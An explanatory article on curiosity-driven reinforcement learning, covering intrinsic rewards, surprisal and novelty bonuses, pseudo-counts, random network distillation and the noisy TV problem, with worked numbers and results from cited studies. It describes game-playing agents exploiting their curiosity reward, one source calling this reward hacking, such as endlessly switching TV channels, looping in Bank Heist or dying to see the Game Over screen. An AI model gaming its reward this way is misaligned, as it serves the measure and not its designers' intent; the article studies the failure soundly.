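# Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agents and degenerate novelty seeking

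## What does it mean to reward an agent for curiosity?

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program earns reward for encountering things that it failed to predict, has rarely seen or can still learn about. This reward supplements or replaces the reward for doing a task. Researchers turned to it because many tasks give no feedback until they are nearly finished. The method fails through degenerate novelty seeking, in which the program keeps collecting its curiosity reward from something that teaches it nothing, such as a screen of static.

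### Agents, policies and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error. A learner, the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state (in a video game, roughly, where everything on the screen is), the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions: it gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

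G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yuan (2022) notes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that only the next reward counts when γ = 0. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards carry.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in many problems nearly every reward is zero, and the agent receives its first nonzero reward only after a long run of actions. This is the sparse-reward problem. Training strengthens actions that led to reward, so it has nothing to strengthen in an agent that has never received one.

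The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and jewels in chambers full of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) divides the route to the key into five tasks: climbing down a ladder, climbing down a rope, climbing down a second ladder, jumping over a skull, and climbing up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key by luck is the product of the chances of completing each task. If random actions completed each task one time in ten (an invented figure), they would reach the key once in 100,000 tries. Salimans and Chen report that random actions in the real game produce a reward about once every half a million steps.

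If each step along a path offers two actions, one that leads onward and one that sends the agent back to the start, an agent that acts at random needs on the order of 2^N actions to finish a path of N steps. That is about a million actions for twenty steps and about a billion for thirty.

The game Montezuma's Revenge is no longer an open problem, but it matters historically because researchers demonstrated so many curiosity methods on it. Most agents published before 2016 averaged close to zero. By 2020, Go-Explore, the program described in *First return, then explore* (2020), scored so high that the game's counter overflowed at one million and the testing software recorded a reward of minus one million.

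### Adding curiosity to the task

Psychologists distinguish between doing something for an outside reward and doing it for its own sake. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one who finds it interesting and one who needs the grade. Reinforcement learning has borrowed this distinction. Extrinsic reward comes from the task, such as points in a game, while the agent computes intrinsic reward from its own predictions, memory or learning.

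An extrinsic reward does not depend on the agent's past experience, so a key worth 100 points is still worth 100 points on the thousandth visit. An intrinsic reward does depend on that experience, and the reward for visiting the same room should shrink as the agent gets to know it. This decline drives the agent to move on. As Barto stresses, the same algorithm can learn from either kind of reward, and the designer's work lies in defining the reward.

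Usually the designer adds the two together. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the sum in its common form:

r = r_e + β · r_i

Here r_e is the extrinsic reward, r_i is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight given to curiosity. When r_i is added during training to make the agent explore more, it is called an exploration bonus.

β has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a maze gives 1 point at the exit, an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and the intrinsic reward averages 0.5 per step. Ignoring discounting, an agent with β = 1 gets 500 points per attempt from curiosity and 1 from the exit, so it has almost no reason to look for the exit. With β = 0.001, it gets half a point from curiosity, which still separates one wandering path from another but doesn't outweigh the exit. Published weights are often about this size. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025),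 the best of the weights tested for two learning algorithms in two game-like worlds were between 0.001 and 0.005. These figures are rough because each setting was tested with a single training run, and they don't carry over to other methods because the scale of the intrinsic reward differs between methods.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, write that the curiosity bonus is usually scaled by one fixed, hand-tuned weight, and that results are highly sensitive to its value. They object that two states can carry the same bonus even when exploring from only one of them leads to the task's reward. They train a small network to set the weight for each state.

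Tuning matters because, as *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) explains, the policy that maximises the sum of the task reward and the curiosity bonus may not maximise the task reward alone. The two policies eventually coincide if the bonus fades, but a bonus that persists can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also raises this risk. Some designers therefore reduce the bonus's weight during training.

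In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge with no task reward, only the curiosity bonus r_i. The bonus is the error one neural network makes in imitating a second network, which is random and fixed. This error tends to be large on unfamiliar screens. Without ever receiving the game's score, the agents found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run reached 21. Their scores also rose, with a best result of 6,700 points, because some actions that earn points, such as opening a door with a key, also lead to rooms the agent has not seen. The scores later fell because once picking up an object had become routine, doing it again earned no bonus, and the agents had no reason to repeat it.

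That is an impressive result for an agent with no task, but it is partly due to the game's design. The designers put new rooms behind the same obstacles that players earn points for passing, so an agent looking for new screens ends up playing rather well. Other environments may not link novelty to score in this way.

### Surprise, novelty and two kinds of uncertainty

Many agents need a world model to compute an intrinsic reward. The world model predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it sees and does. A good measure of how badly the prediction failed is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. An outcome that was assigned a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. If the model assigns a probability of 1/6 to each face of a fair die, any roll has a surprisal of −log₂(1/6), or about 2.58 bits.

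In practice, designers often reward squared prediction error instead of surprisal, because many networks output a single guess rather than probabilities. For a fair six-sided die, the best single guess is 3.5, and its squared error averages about 2.9. Once the agent has learned the best prediction, more throws reduce neither the average squared error nor the average surprisal.

Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met a state, or one like it, regardless of what the world model predicted. A common novelty reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits. After 600 throws of a fair die, each face has come up about 100 times, so the novelty reward for seeing it again has fallen to about 0.1, while its surprisal is still 2.58 bits. A state can also be new but unsurprising, such as a corridor that the agent has never entered but that looks exactly as the world model predicted.

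The die is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which no amount of data removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, someone who hasn't read a book doesn't know what happens in chapter nine, but can find out by reading it.

Most situations mix the two. Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or rigged to always land on six, and the first throw shows a three. The world model assigned that outcome a probability of 1/12 (a half times a sixth), so the surprisal is about 3.58 bits. Exactly one of those bits is information about the die, which is now certainly fair. The other 2.58 come from the randomness of the throw. On the second throw, the surprisal is 2.58 bits, none of which is information about the die.

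An agent that measures only its own error receives the total and cannot see the parts. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write the expected squared error as a sum of three terms:

total error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error caused by randomness in the world. Bias is the error that remains because the model is wrong even when averaged over all the data it might have seen. A book in a script the reader cannot decipher is an example of bias, because nothing in it is random but it stays unpredictable however many pages the reader sees. Variance is the error that comes from having seen too little data, and a curious agent should go where variance is large. Burda and colleagues add a fourth source of error, a training process that fails to find the best predictor available.

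With these terms in hand, the four quantities that most curiosity rewards pay for take a sentence each.

- A reward for surprise pays the surprisal, or the squared prediction error, of what the agent has just observed.
- A reward for novelty pays more the less often the agent has met the state before.
- A reward for information gain pays for how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs, measured as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which for the doubtful die is one bit on the first throw and nothing afterwards.
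- A reward for learning progress pays for how much the agent's predictions or performance have improved over a recent period.

Papers use these labels differently. Aubret and colleagues treat surprise and novelty as separate classes, while Hou and colleagues at one point use novelty as another word for epistemic uncertainty.

### From 1991 to the deep-learning revival

Barto traces the idea of rewarding curiosity back to AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that steered its search by hand-written rules for what counts as interesting. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the reinforcement learning version, beginning with *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). He proposed rewarding the agent whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. The agent would then seek out situations that it predicted badly. As the model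 learned from them, its errors and the reward would shrink, until the agent got "bored" and moved on.

This works if the errors shrink. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, also from 1991, Schmidhuber observed that in a partly random environment such an agent will focus on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", since the reward there never runs out. Later researchers called this the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement instead of error. A second module estimates how reliable the world model is, and the agent receives the change in that estimate as reward, added to any external reward.

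The test used a small world of 100 states that responded partly at random and partly by fixed rules. With the new reward, the world model's error on the fixed rules fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The experiment did not show how much better the new reward was than the old one, because it compared the new reward only with random exploration.

In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber wrote that the first principle had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. Noise or the predictor's computational limits can make that assumption false.

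Little of this had reached mainstream practice by 2016, when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues noted in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most practical systems still explored by simple rules, such as occasionally taking a random action. Counting visits had good theory behind it but was impractical for video games, where the same screen rarely repeats exactly. Their solution, the pseudo-count, uses a model that assigns a probability to each screen. The program measures how much that probability rises after one more viewing. A steep rise means the screen was unfamiliar, and a formula converts the rise into an effective number of visits.

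With a bonus based on this number and β = 0.05, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. One run scored 6,600 points, more than any earlier agent.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues credit a 2017 method by Deepak Pathak and colleagues with reviving the reward for raw prediction error. The method computed the error on features meant to capture only what the agent can affect. A year later, an agent that Burda and colleagues rewarded with both the score and the bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

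### Where the stand-in and the understanding part

All four quantities are computable proxies for understanding, which designers chose because they tend to be high where there is something to learn. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give an example where that tendency fails. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display dark. Play mode keeps the display running, and it responds to button presses with random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows.

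The agent that inspects misses only the display's output, which has no value because the agent could produce it itself by tossing coins. The agent that plays loses the answer, since the alarm might still ring later however long it stays silent. Yet a reward for surprisal is highest for policies that skip the inspection, at every discount factor between 0 and 1. The count-based bonus is also highest for these policies when the agent has at least 64 steps.

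Viteri and colleagues show that some forms of information-gain reward can also favour the less informative policy. The undiscounted total of information gained does not have this fault if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out beforehand. These proofs concern the best possible policy in worlds built for the purpose, and real training may never find that policy. But they establish that the rewards themselves cause the gap between reward and understanding, so a better learning algorithm would not close it.

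## Why does a noisy television hold an agent that is paid for surprise?

Many agents get their curiosity reward from prediction error. If a maze contains a television and the agent has a button that switches it to a random channel, the agent may keep pressing the button instead of looking for the exit, because it can't predict the next channel and so each press can earn more reward.

### Paying for prediction error

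A prediction-error agent goes through the same four operations again and again.

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the screen x into a shorter list of numbers, its features, written φ(x).
2. The world model takes the current screen and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next screen.
3. The agent acts, the encoder processes the screen that follows, and the program pays the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features.
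4. Training adjusts the world model so that it would make a smaller error on the same step next time.

As a formula, with f for the world model, xₜ for the current screen and aₜ for the action, the reward is:

r_i = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

If we treat the world model's output as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, this squared error equals the surprisal, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.

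Meanwhile, training pushes the policy towards actions that make the world model's prediction error large. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, write this as a single objective that the policy maximises and the world model minimises. Where the world model can reduce its errors, these opposing goals keep the agent moving on to new situations, as Schmidhuber intended.

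### What the features keep

An agent could skip the encoder and predict pixels directly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain the danger with the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps receiving reward for watching the leaves, although they are irrelevant to anything it does. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that represent what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not the leaves.

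To get them without designing them by hand, they trained the encoder on a different problem, called inverse dynamics. A forward model starts from an action and predicts the result. An inverse model starts from two successive screens and guesses which action came between them:

âₜ = g(φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊₁))

Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together so that the guess âₜ matches the real action as often as possible. When the agent turns left, the walls slide right across its view, so an encoder that tracks the walls improves the guess. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so they give no clue to the action, and training does not push the encoder to represent them. The world model then predicts the encoder's features, and its prediction error is the reward.

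With this training target, the encoder is more likely to keep the effects of the agent's own actions than to keep the other car. A car coming out of a side street reveals little about which action the agent just took, so the encoder may discard it along with the leaves. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that inverse-dynamics features may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

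The method did well in its first tests. One was a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, where the only task reward was a single point for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest was 350 steps, an agent without curiosity never found it, and neither did one that predicted pixels. Pathak and colleagues ran each setting three times, and the agent with inverse-dynamics features reached a perfect score in two of its three runs (66%).

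Burda and colleagues compared these features with those of a much cruder encoder, whose weights are random and never change. This encoder still gives different outputs for different screens, and it gives the world model a fixed target to learn, whereas a trained encoder changes as it learns, which shifts the reward. But random features aren't chosen for their usefulness, so they may lose important details and preserve useless ones. Pixel prediction performed poorly in every environment in this comparison, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error.

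Random features performed surprisingly well during training, but learned features transferred better to new levels. After training on a daytime level of Super Mario Bros., agents with either kind of feature had a head start on another daytime level. Only the agent with learned inverse-dynamics features had a head start on a night level with different colours.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

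Burda and colleagues then studied how such agents behave when curiosity is their only reward. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. Outside the maze experiments, the agents generally received no task reward.

The agents also received no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, for example, longer games bring higher scores, so an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive would play well without any curiosity. Without the signal, losing the last life is another change of screen, and the agent has reason to avoid it only if what follows is easy to predict.

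Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, and the percentages don't measure how large the margins were. Still, the agents' reward did not include the game score.

Breakout suits a curiosity-driven agent because the screen becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each hit earns points and leaves a more irregular wall. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so keeping the ball in play raises both the curiosity reward and the score. Super Mario Bros. is similar because unfamiliar scenery lies further along the route. An agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered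 11 levels.

In some games, the curious agent can score lower than random play. Burda and colleagues give Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples. They attribute the low scores either to a weak connection between the score and what the agent explores, or to inefficient exploration.

Pong most clearly separates seeking novelty from trying to win. Burda and colleagues had two curious players, which shared part of one network, play against each other. Neither was rewarded for winning points. Their rallies grew longer, presumably because a ball in play keeps producing new situations while a lost point leads back to a familiar start. Eventually the rallies lasted so long that the game software broke, cycling through random background colours and no longer responding to the controls. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, the agent also prolonged the game instead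 of winning when it played against Pong's built-in opponent.

The same account reports that in Bowling, the curious agent outscored agents trained directly on a capped version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, so seeking surprise also earned points. Burda and colleagues found that agents generally avoided dying because it returned them to the familiar opening, but Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* reports that agents sometimes died on purpose to see the Game Over screen.

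A noise trap can even produce a good score. Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in their games, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found one in gameplay videos of an inverse-dynamics agent playing Bank Heist. In this game, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. The agent learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions.

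Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which earned it points. As the score rose, the average amount of maze the car covered fell sharply. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues changed the reward to discount noise, the car covered more of the maze but scored poorly. Comparing agents with random play by score alone would therefore make the trapped agent look like the better explorer.

### Ten channels against twenty rooms

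A small calculation with invented numbers shows why noise can outbid a whole building. Suppose a house has twenty rooms. The first visit to a room pays 4 bits of surprisal, and each return pays half as much as the visit before, because the world model has learned something. However often the agent comes back, one room can never pay more than

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 bits

and the whole house can never pay more than 20 × 8 = 160 bits.

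The house also has a television with ten equally likely channels and a button that picks one at random. A world model that has learned the odds perfectly gives each channel a probability of 1/10, so the agent earns log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, for every press, no matter how many times it has pressed before. After 48 presses it has earned 159.5 bits. The 49th press brings the total to 162.8, more than the agent could earn from all the rooms together.

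A large enough flow of small surprises can keep the agent from entering new rooms, even though a first visit to a room earns a reward of 4 bits and a press earns only 3.32, because rooms take time to reach. If the next room is ten steps away and the agent earns nothing on the way, it gives up ten presses, worth about 33 bits, to collect 4.

Jarrett and colleagues give the general rule. Average surprisal splits into two parts:

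average surprisal = entropy of the outcome + error in the model's probabilities

The average surprise is the entropy of the outcome plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy measures the randomness of the outcome itself, and for the television it is 3.32 bits. Suppose the model at first expects channel one 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. Each press then gives the agent an average reward of 5.99 bits. As the model learns that the channels are equally likely, the 2.67 bits of divergence disappear, but the 3.32 bits of entropy remain.

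Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has already seen every show on every channel still cannot predict which one comes next. As with the die, the squared error stays above zero, because the best single prediction is a blur of all ten pictures, which matches none of them.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, or scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. The agent learns nothing useful for its task by watching the television, but the world model's error is highest there and never falls.

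Noise can leave an agent rewarded for surprise with a worse world model than it would have with no curiosity at all. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several exploration methods in an environment where some cells produce random observations. An agent that moved at random reduced its model's average error to about 2.35 by step 35,000, while the agent rewarded for raw prediction error ended with a higher average error.

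### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues actually built the television experiment, in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal and nothing before that.

In the maze without a television, an agent with only the task reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then placed a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. They ran the test with inverse-dynamics features and with random features.

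The television drastically slowed learning for both, but with enough training, some agents came to reach the goal consistently. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that agents sometimes left the television when their surroundings seemed more interesting than whatever was on next. That fits the twenty-room calculation, where a nearby unexplored room can give more reward than another press. The task reward probably helped too, since it does not shrink with familiarity and so gives an agent that stumbles on the goal a few times a lasting reason to return.

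Burda and colleagues found a severe delay, from which some agents recovered. Retellings tend to overstate this result. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent in this experiment as learning to switch channels forever. The delay is still a serious drawback, because the designers had added curiosity to speed up the search. It came from one television in a maze of nine rooms, and a richer source of noise or a more distant goal could well make it longer.

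### Noise that is simply there and noise that the agent triggers

The maze result seems surprising because inverse-dynamics features were meant to ignore things like television static. Pathak and colleagues had tested this in the Doom maze by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved the same task without the noise, did much worse.

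The two experiments differ in whether the agent controls the noise. The static in the Doom maze played whatever the agent did. It gave no clue to the agent's last action, so the encoder could leave it out of the features, and it would then add nothing to the error in predicting them.

A television with a remote control has the opposite effect on the encoder. An abrupt change in the picture is evidence of whether the agent pressed the button, so training rewards the encoder for keeping information about the picture. If each observation is a single frame, the inverse model can detect a change of channel only when the features of the old and new pictures differ, so the features must carry some information about which picture is showing. The world model then fails to predict that information for the next picture.

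Agents often receive the last few frames together, so the encoder could discard the picture itself and record only that a change had just happened, which is predictable from the button press. But nothing in the training favours this solution over the others.

Random features are not designed to provide either kind of protection. A fixed random network responds to whatever is on the screen, including static that the agent cannot influence.

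Jarrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of noise. One is entirely random, one depends on the state, such as an object wandering at random in one part of the world, and one depends on the action. They conclude from earlier work that inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter out the entirely random kind but may fail when actions trigger the noise.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested noise that the agent triggers itself in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next game frame with randomly chosen photographs, and trained the agents on curiosity alone. Inverse-dynamics agents did better than pixel-predicting ones without this action, but both got stuck on the noise when it was available.

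The evidence that these features withstand noise the agent doesn't trigger is less clear than the Doom result suggests. Savinov and colleagues used a different set of 3D mazes, whose layout changed with every attempt, and filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a "television". Each visit to the goal earned 10 points. They compared the scores of an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity and an agent with no curiosity bonus, averaging each over 30 runs.

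| Condition | No curiosity bonus | Inverse-dynamics curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| No television | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Noise that plays regardless | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Noise that an action triggers | 9.8 | 7.6 |

The curious agent did about as badly with untriggered noise (the middle row) as with triggered noise. It should have kept most of its score if the features had screened out the untriggered noise and nothing else had gone wrong. But the agent without a curiosity bonus also lost more than half its score, and it had no curiosity reward for the noise to corrupt. Much of the damage must therefore come from the policy, which has to choose actions from the same noisy observations. The results show that filtering noise out of the reward is not enough to protect the agent, but not that untriggered noise trapped the curious agent.

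Savinov and colleagues also found a distraction they had not added on purpose, the fire button in the mazes' standard controls. Firing is useless for finding the goal, but in the harder mazes the curious agent learned to shoot until it ran out of ammunition. With no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, against 191 for an agent that received no reward of any kind.

Savinov and Lillicrap note that the result of a shot should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it seems to take more knowledge of physics than the agent has. Removing the fire button barely helped. Coverage rose to 87, compared with 217 for the agent without rewards. Savinov and colleagues suspect from the videos that the agent now lingered near walls with varied textures, because a small movement close to a wall changes the view most. Anything that such an agent's actions change faster than its world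 model can learn can act as a television for it.

The controls can also supply the noise. Researchers often run Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In the work that introduced random network distillation, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in predicting the random features of the next screen. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, sticky actions kept it from predicting whether one more step would take it across or leave it where it was, and the two outcomes look very different.

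This agent averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity bonus averaged 2,497. Inverse-dynamics features probably wouldn't fix the problem, because they are designed to keep information that includes the agent's own position.

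## Do rewards for new states avoid the trap?

An agent can also be rewarded for reaching states it has rarely seen, even if they were predictable. With a television that has ten channels, the agent soon sees every picture many times, so the reward shrinks. Whether this keeps the agent from getting stuck at the television depends on which states the program counts as the same.

### Why the bonus shrinks with the square root

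The usual count-based bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, including the current one. The formula comes from the theory of small problems, in which a program can list every state and count the visits to each. Bellemare and colleagues start from a 2008 method by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman, which scores an action by adding its average reward so far, the discounted value of the states it has led to, and a bonus of β/√N. In this method, N counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state.

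The bonus β/√N uses a square root because the error in an average of N noisy tries is typically proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many tries halve the error. Adding the bonus to the average gives an optimistic estimate, near the top of the range consistent with the data.

Suppose β = 1, and one action has averaged 0.5 points over 100 tries, which gives it a score of 0.6. A second action has averaged 0.3 over four tries. Its score is 0.8, so the agent tries it again. If the average stays at 0.3, the score drops below 0.6 after the twelfth try, and the agent returns to the first action for the time being.

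With a bonus of β/N, the agent would give up on the second action after five tries, even though the low average might still be due to bad luck. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that this bonus cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, whatever the value of β.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) note in *#Exploration* that methods like Strehl and Littman's require the agent to recompute the best plan at every step, which is practical only when there are few states. A video game has far too many, and almost every screen the agent meets would have a visit count of zero.

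### Deriving a count from a probability

The pseudo-count is computed from a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Unlike a world model, it does not predict what comes next. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a screen x before the agent sees x, and ρ′ the probability after training on that one extra view.

If the model were a simple tally, ρ would be the number of times x had appeared divided by the total number of screens, and one more view would add one to both. Bellemare and colleagues require the same of any density model, with an unknown count N̂ and an unknown total n̂:

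ρ = N̂ / n̂

ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting that into the second gives ρ′(N̂/ρ + 1) = N̂ + 1, and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus at β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count and the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N̂ is zero. With β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.5 when N̂ is zero and about 0.005 when N̂ is 100.

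They tested the idea on Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The chicken alternately waited and walked for 250,000 frames at a time, and the program tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side. It was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, so they are better for ranking screens by familiarity than for measuring how familiar each screen is.

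The density model also has to learn more slowly as it gathers data. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) discusses this condition for neural networks. If a model always moves its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest screen, the formula gives a screen that appears a tenth of the time a pseudo-count of about 10 however long the agent watches, so the bonus stops falling.

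Bellemare and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions about the density model, that the information gained from a view is at most 1/N̂. Kolter and Ng's result then implies that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. This information is about which screens occur, and a model can be perfectly accurate about that without capturing how the game works.

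### Ten channels, then static

After 1,000 presses on the ten-channel television, each channel has appeared about 100 times. For a tally, ρ = 100/1,000 and ρ′ = 101/1,001, and the formula gives a count of exactly 100. The bonus has fallen to a tenth of its value at the first view. Ten presses now yield about as much bonus as one visit to a new room, so an agent ten steps from the next room does about equally well by leaving or staying, and every further press makes leaving more attractive. By contrast, the surprisal of each press would still be 3.32 bits.

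If the channels are replaced with random static, even a tiny screen of 64 black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible images, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The agent would probably have to watch several billion of them before seeing a repeat. A program that counts exact screens therefore gives the full bonus for practically every press.

With a density model, the bonus for the same static can fall even though no screen appears twice. Suppose the model treats the pixels as independent and estimates how often each one is white. After n screens, seeing another screen multiplies the probability the model assigns to that exact screen by about 1 + 64/n, which makes the pseudo-count about n/64. After 6,400 screens, the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus has fallen to a tenth.

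Tang and colleagues grouped screens more crudely. Their program computes k random weighted sums of a screen's pixel values and keeps only the sign of each. This gives a k-bit code, called a hash, which similar screens tend to share. The program counts codes instead of screens and gives a reward of β/√N for a screen whose code has appeared N times.

The length of the code determines how finely the program tells screens apart. These are average scores in two Atari games after 50 million steps of training:

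| Code length | Frostbite | Venture |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 bits | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 bits | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 bits | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 bits | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 bits | 1,117 | 306 |

A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, too few to distinguish all the situations that matter. In Frostbite, a 512-bit code changed with trivial details of the image, so nearly every screen counted as new, and the agent did worse than with no bonus. The longest code did best in Venture, so no single length suits every game.

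The same group also designed a code by hand for Montezuma's Revenge, using facts from the game's memory such as the room number and the player's position. The agent averaged 5,661 points. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the average fell to 1,672. The agent could collect rewards for new states by watching enemies move at a distance, so it had less reason to enter other rooms.

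Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers lowered the average less, to 3,112, which surprised Tang and colleagues. One possible reason is that random numbers make every place look newer, while real enemy positions do this mainly for rooms with enemies.

### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation, the method by Burda and colleagues that carried agents through most of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, needs neither a tally nor a density model. The fixed random network, called the target f, turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The imitator, f̂, trains on the screens the agent meets to produce the same list, and the reward is the gap between them:

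r_i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary, but the imitator predicts it better the more often it has seen similar screens. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained an imitator mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as they included more examples.

An imitator could in principle learn to copy the target on every possible screen, which would end the reward everywhere, but it did not do so in this test. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of the method: its signal gradually disappears, and it depends on how the designer initialises the random network.

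The method was meant to remove the noisy TV problem. A prediction-error agent has to guess the next channel, which is random, whereas the imitator only has to respond to the channel now on the screen, and the right response to a given picture is always the same. With ten channels, the imitator has ten responses to learn, and once it has learned them, pressing the button earns almost no reward.

Endless static is harder to handle because every screen is new. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) tested something similar with the Random Disco Maze, where each piece of wall is randomly given one of five colours at every step. The agent received no task reward, and touching a wall ended the attempt. An agent with random network distillation learned to avoid the walls but did not explore. Moving back and forth between two positions was enough to earn novelty rewards, since the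 colours made each view new.

In ordinary Atari games, the method's results were mixed. Burda and colleagues compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, in six games known for rare rewards:

| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
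| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The bonus made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and little or none in the other three. In a longer experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, one run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and reached 17,500 points.

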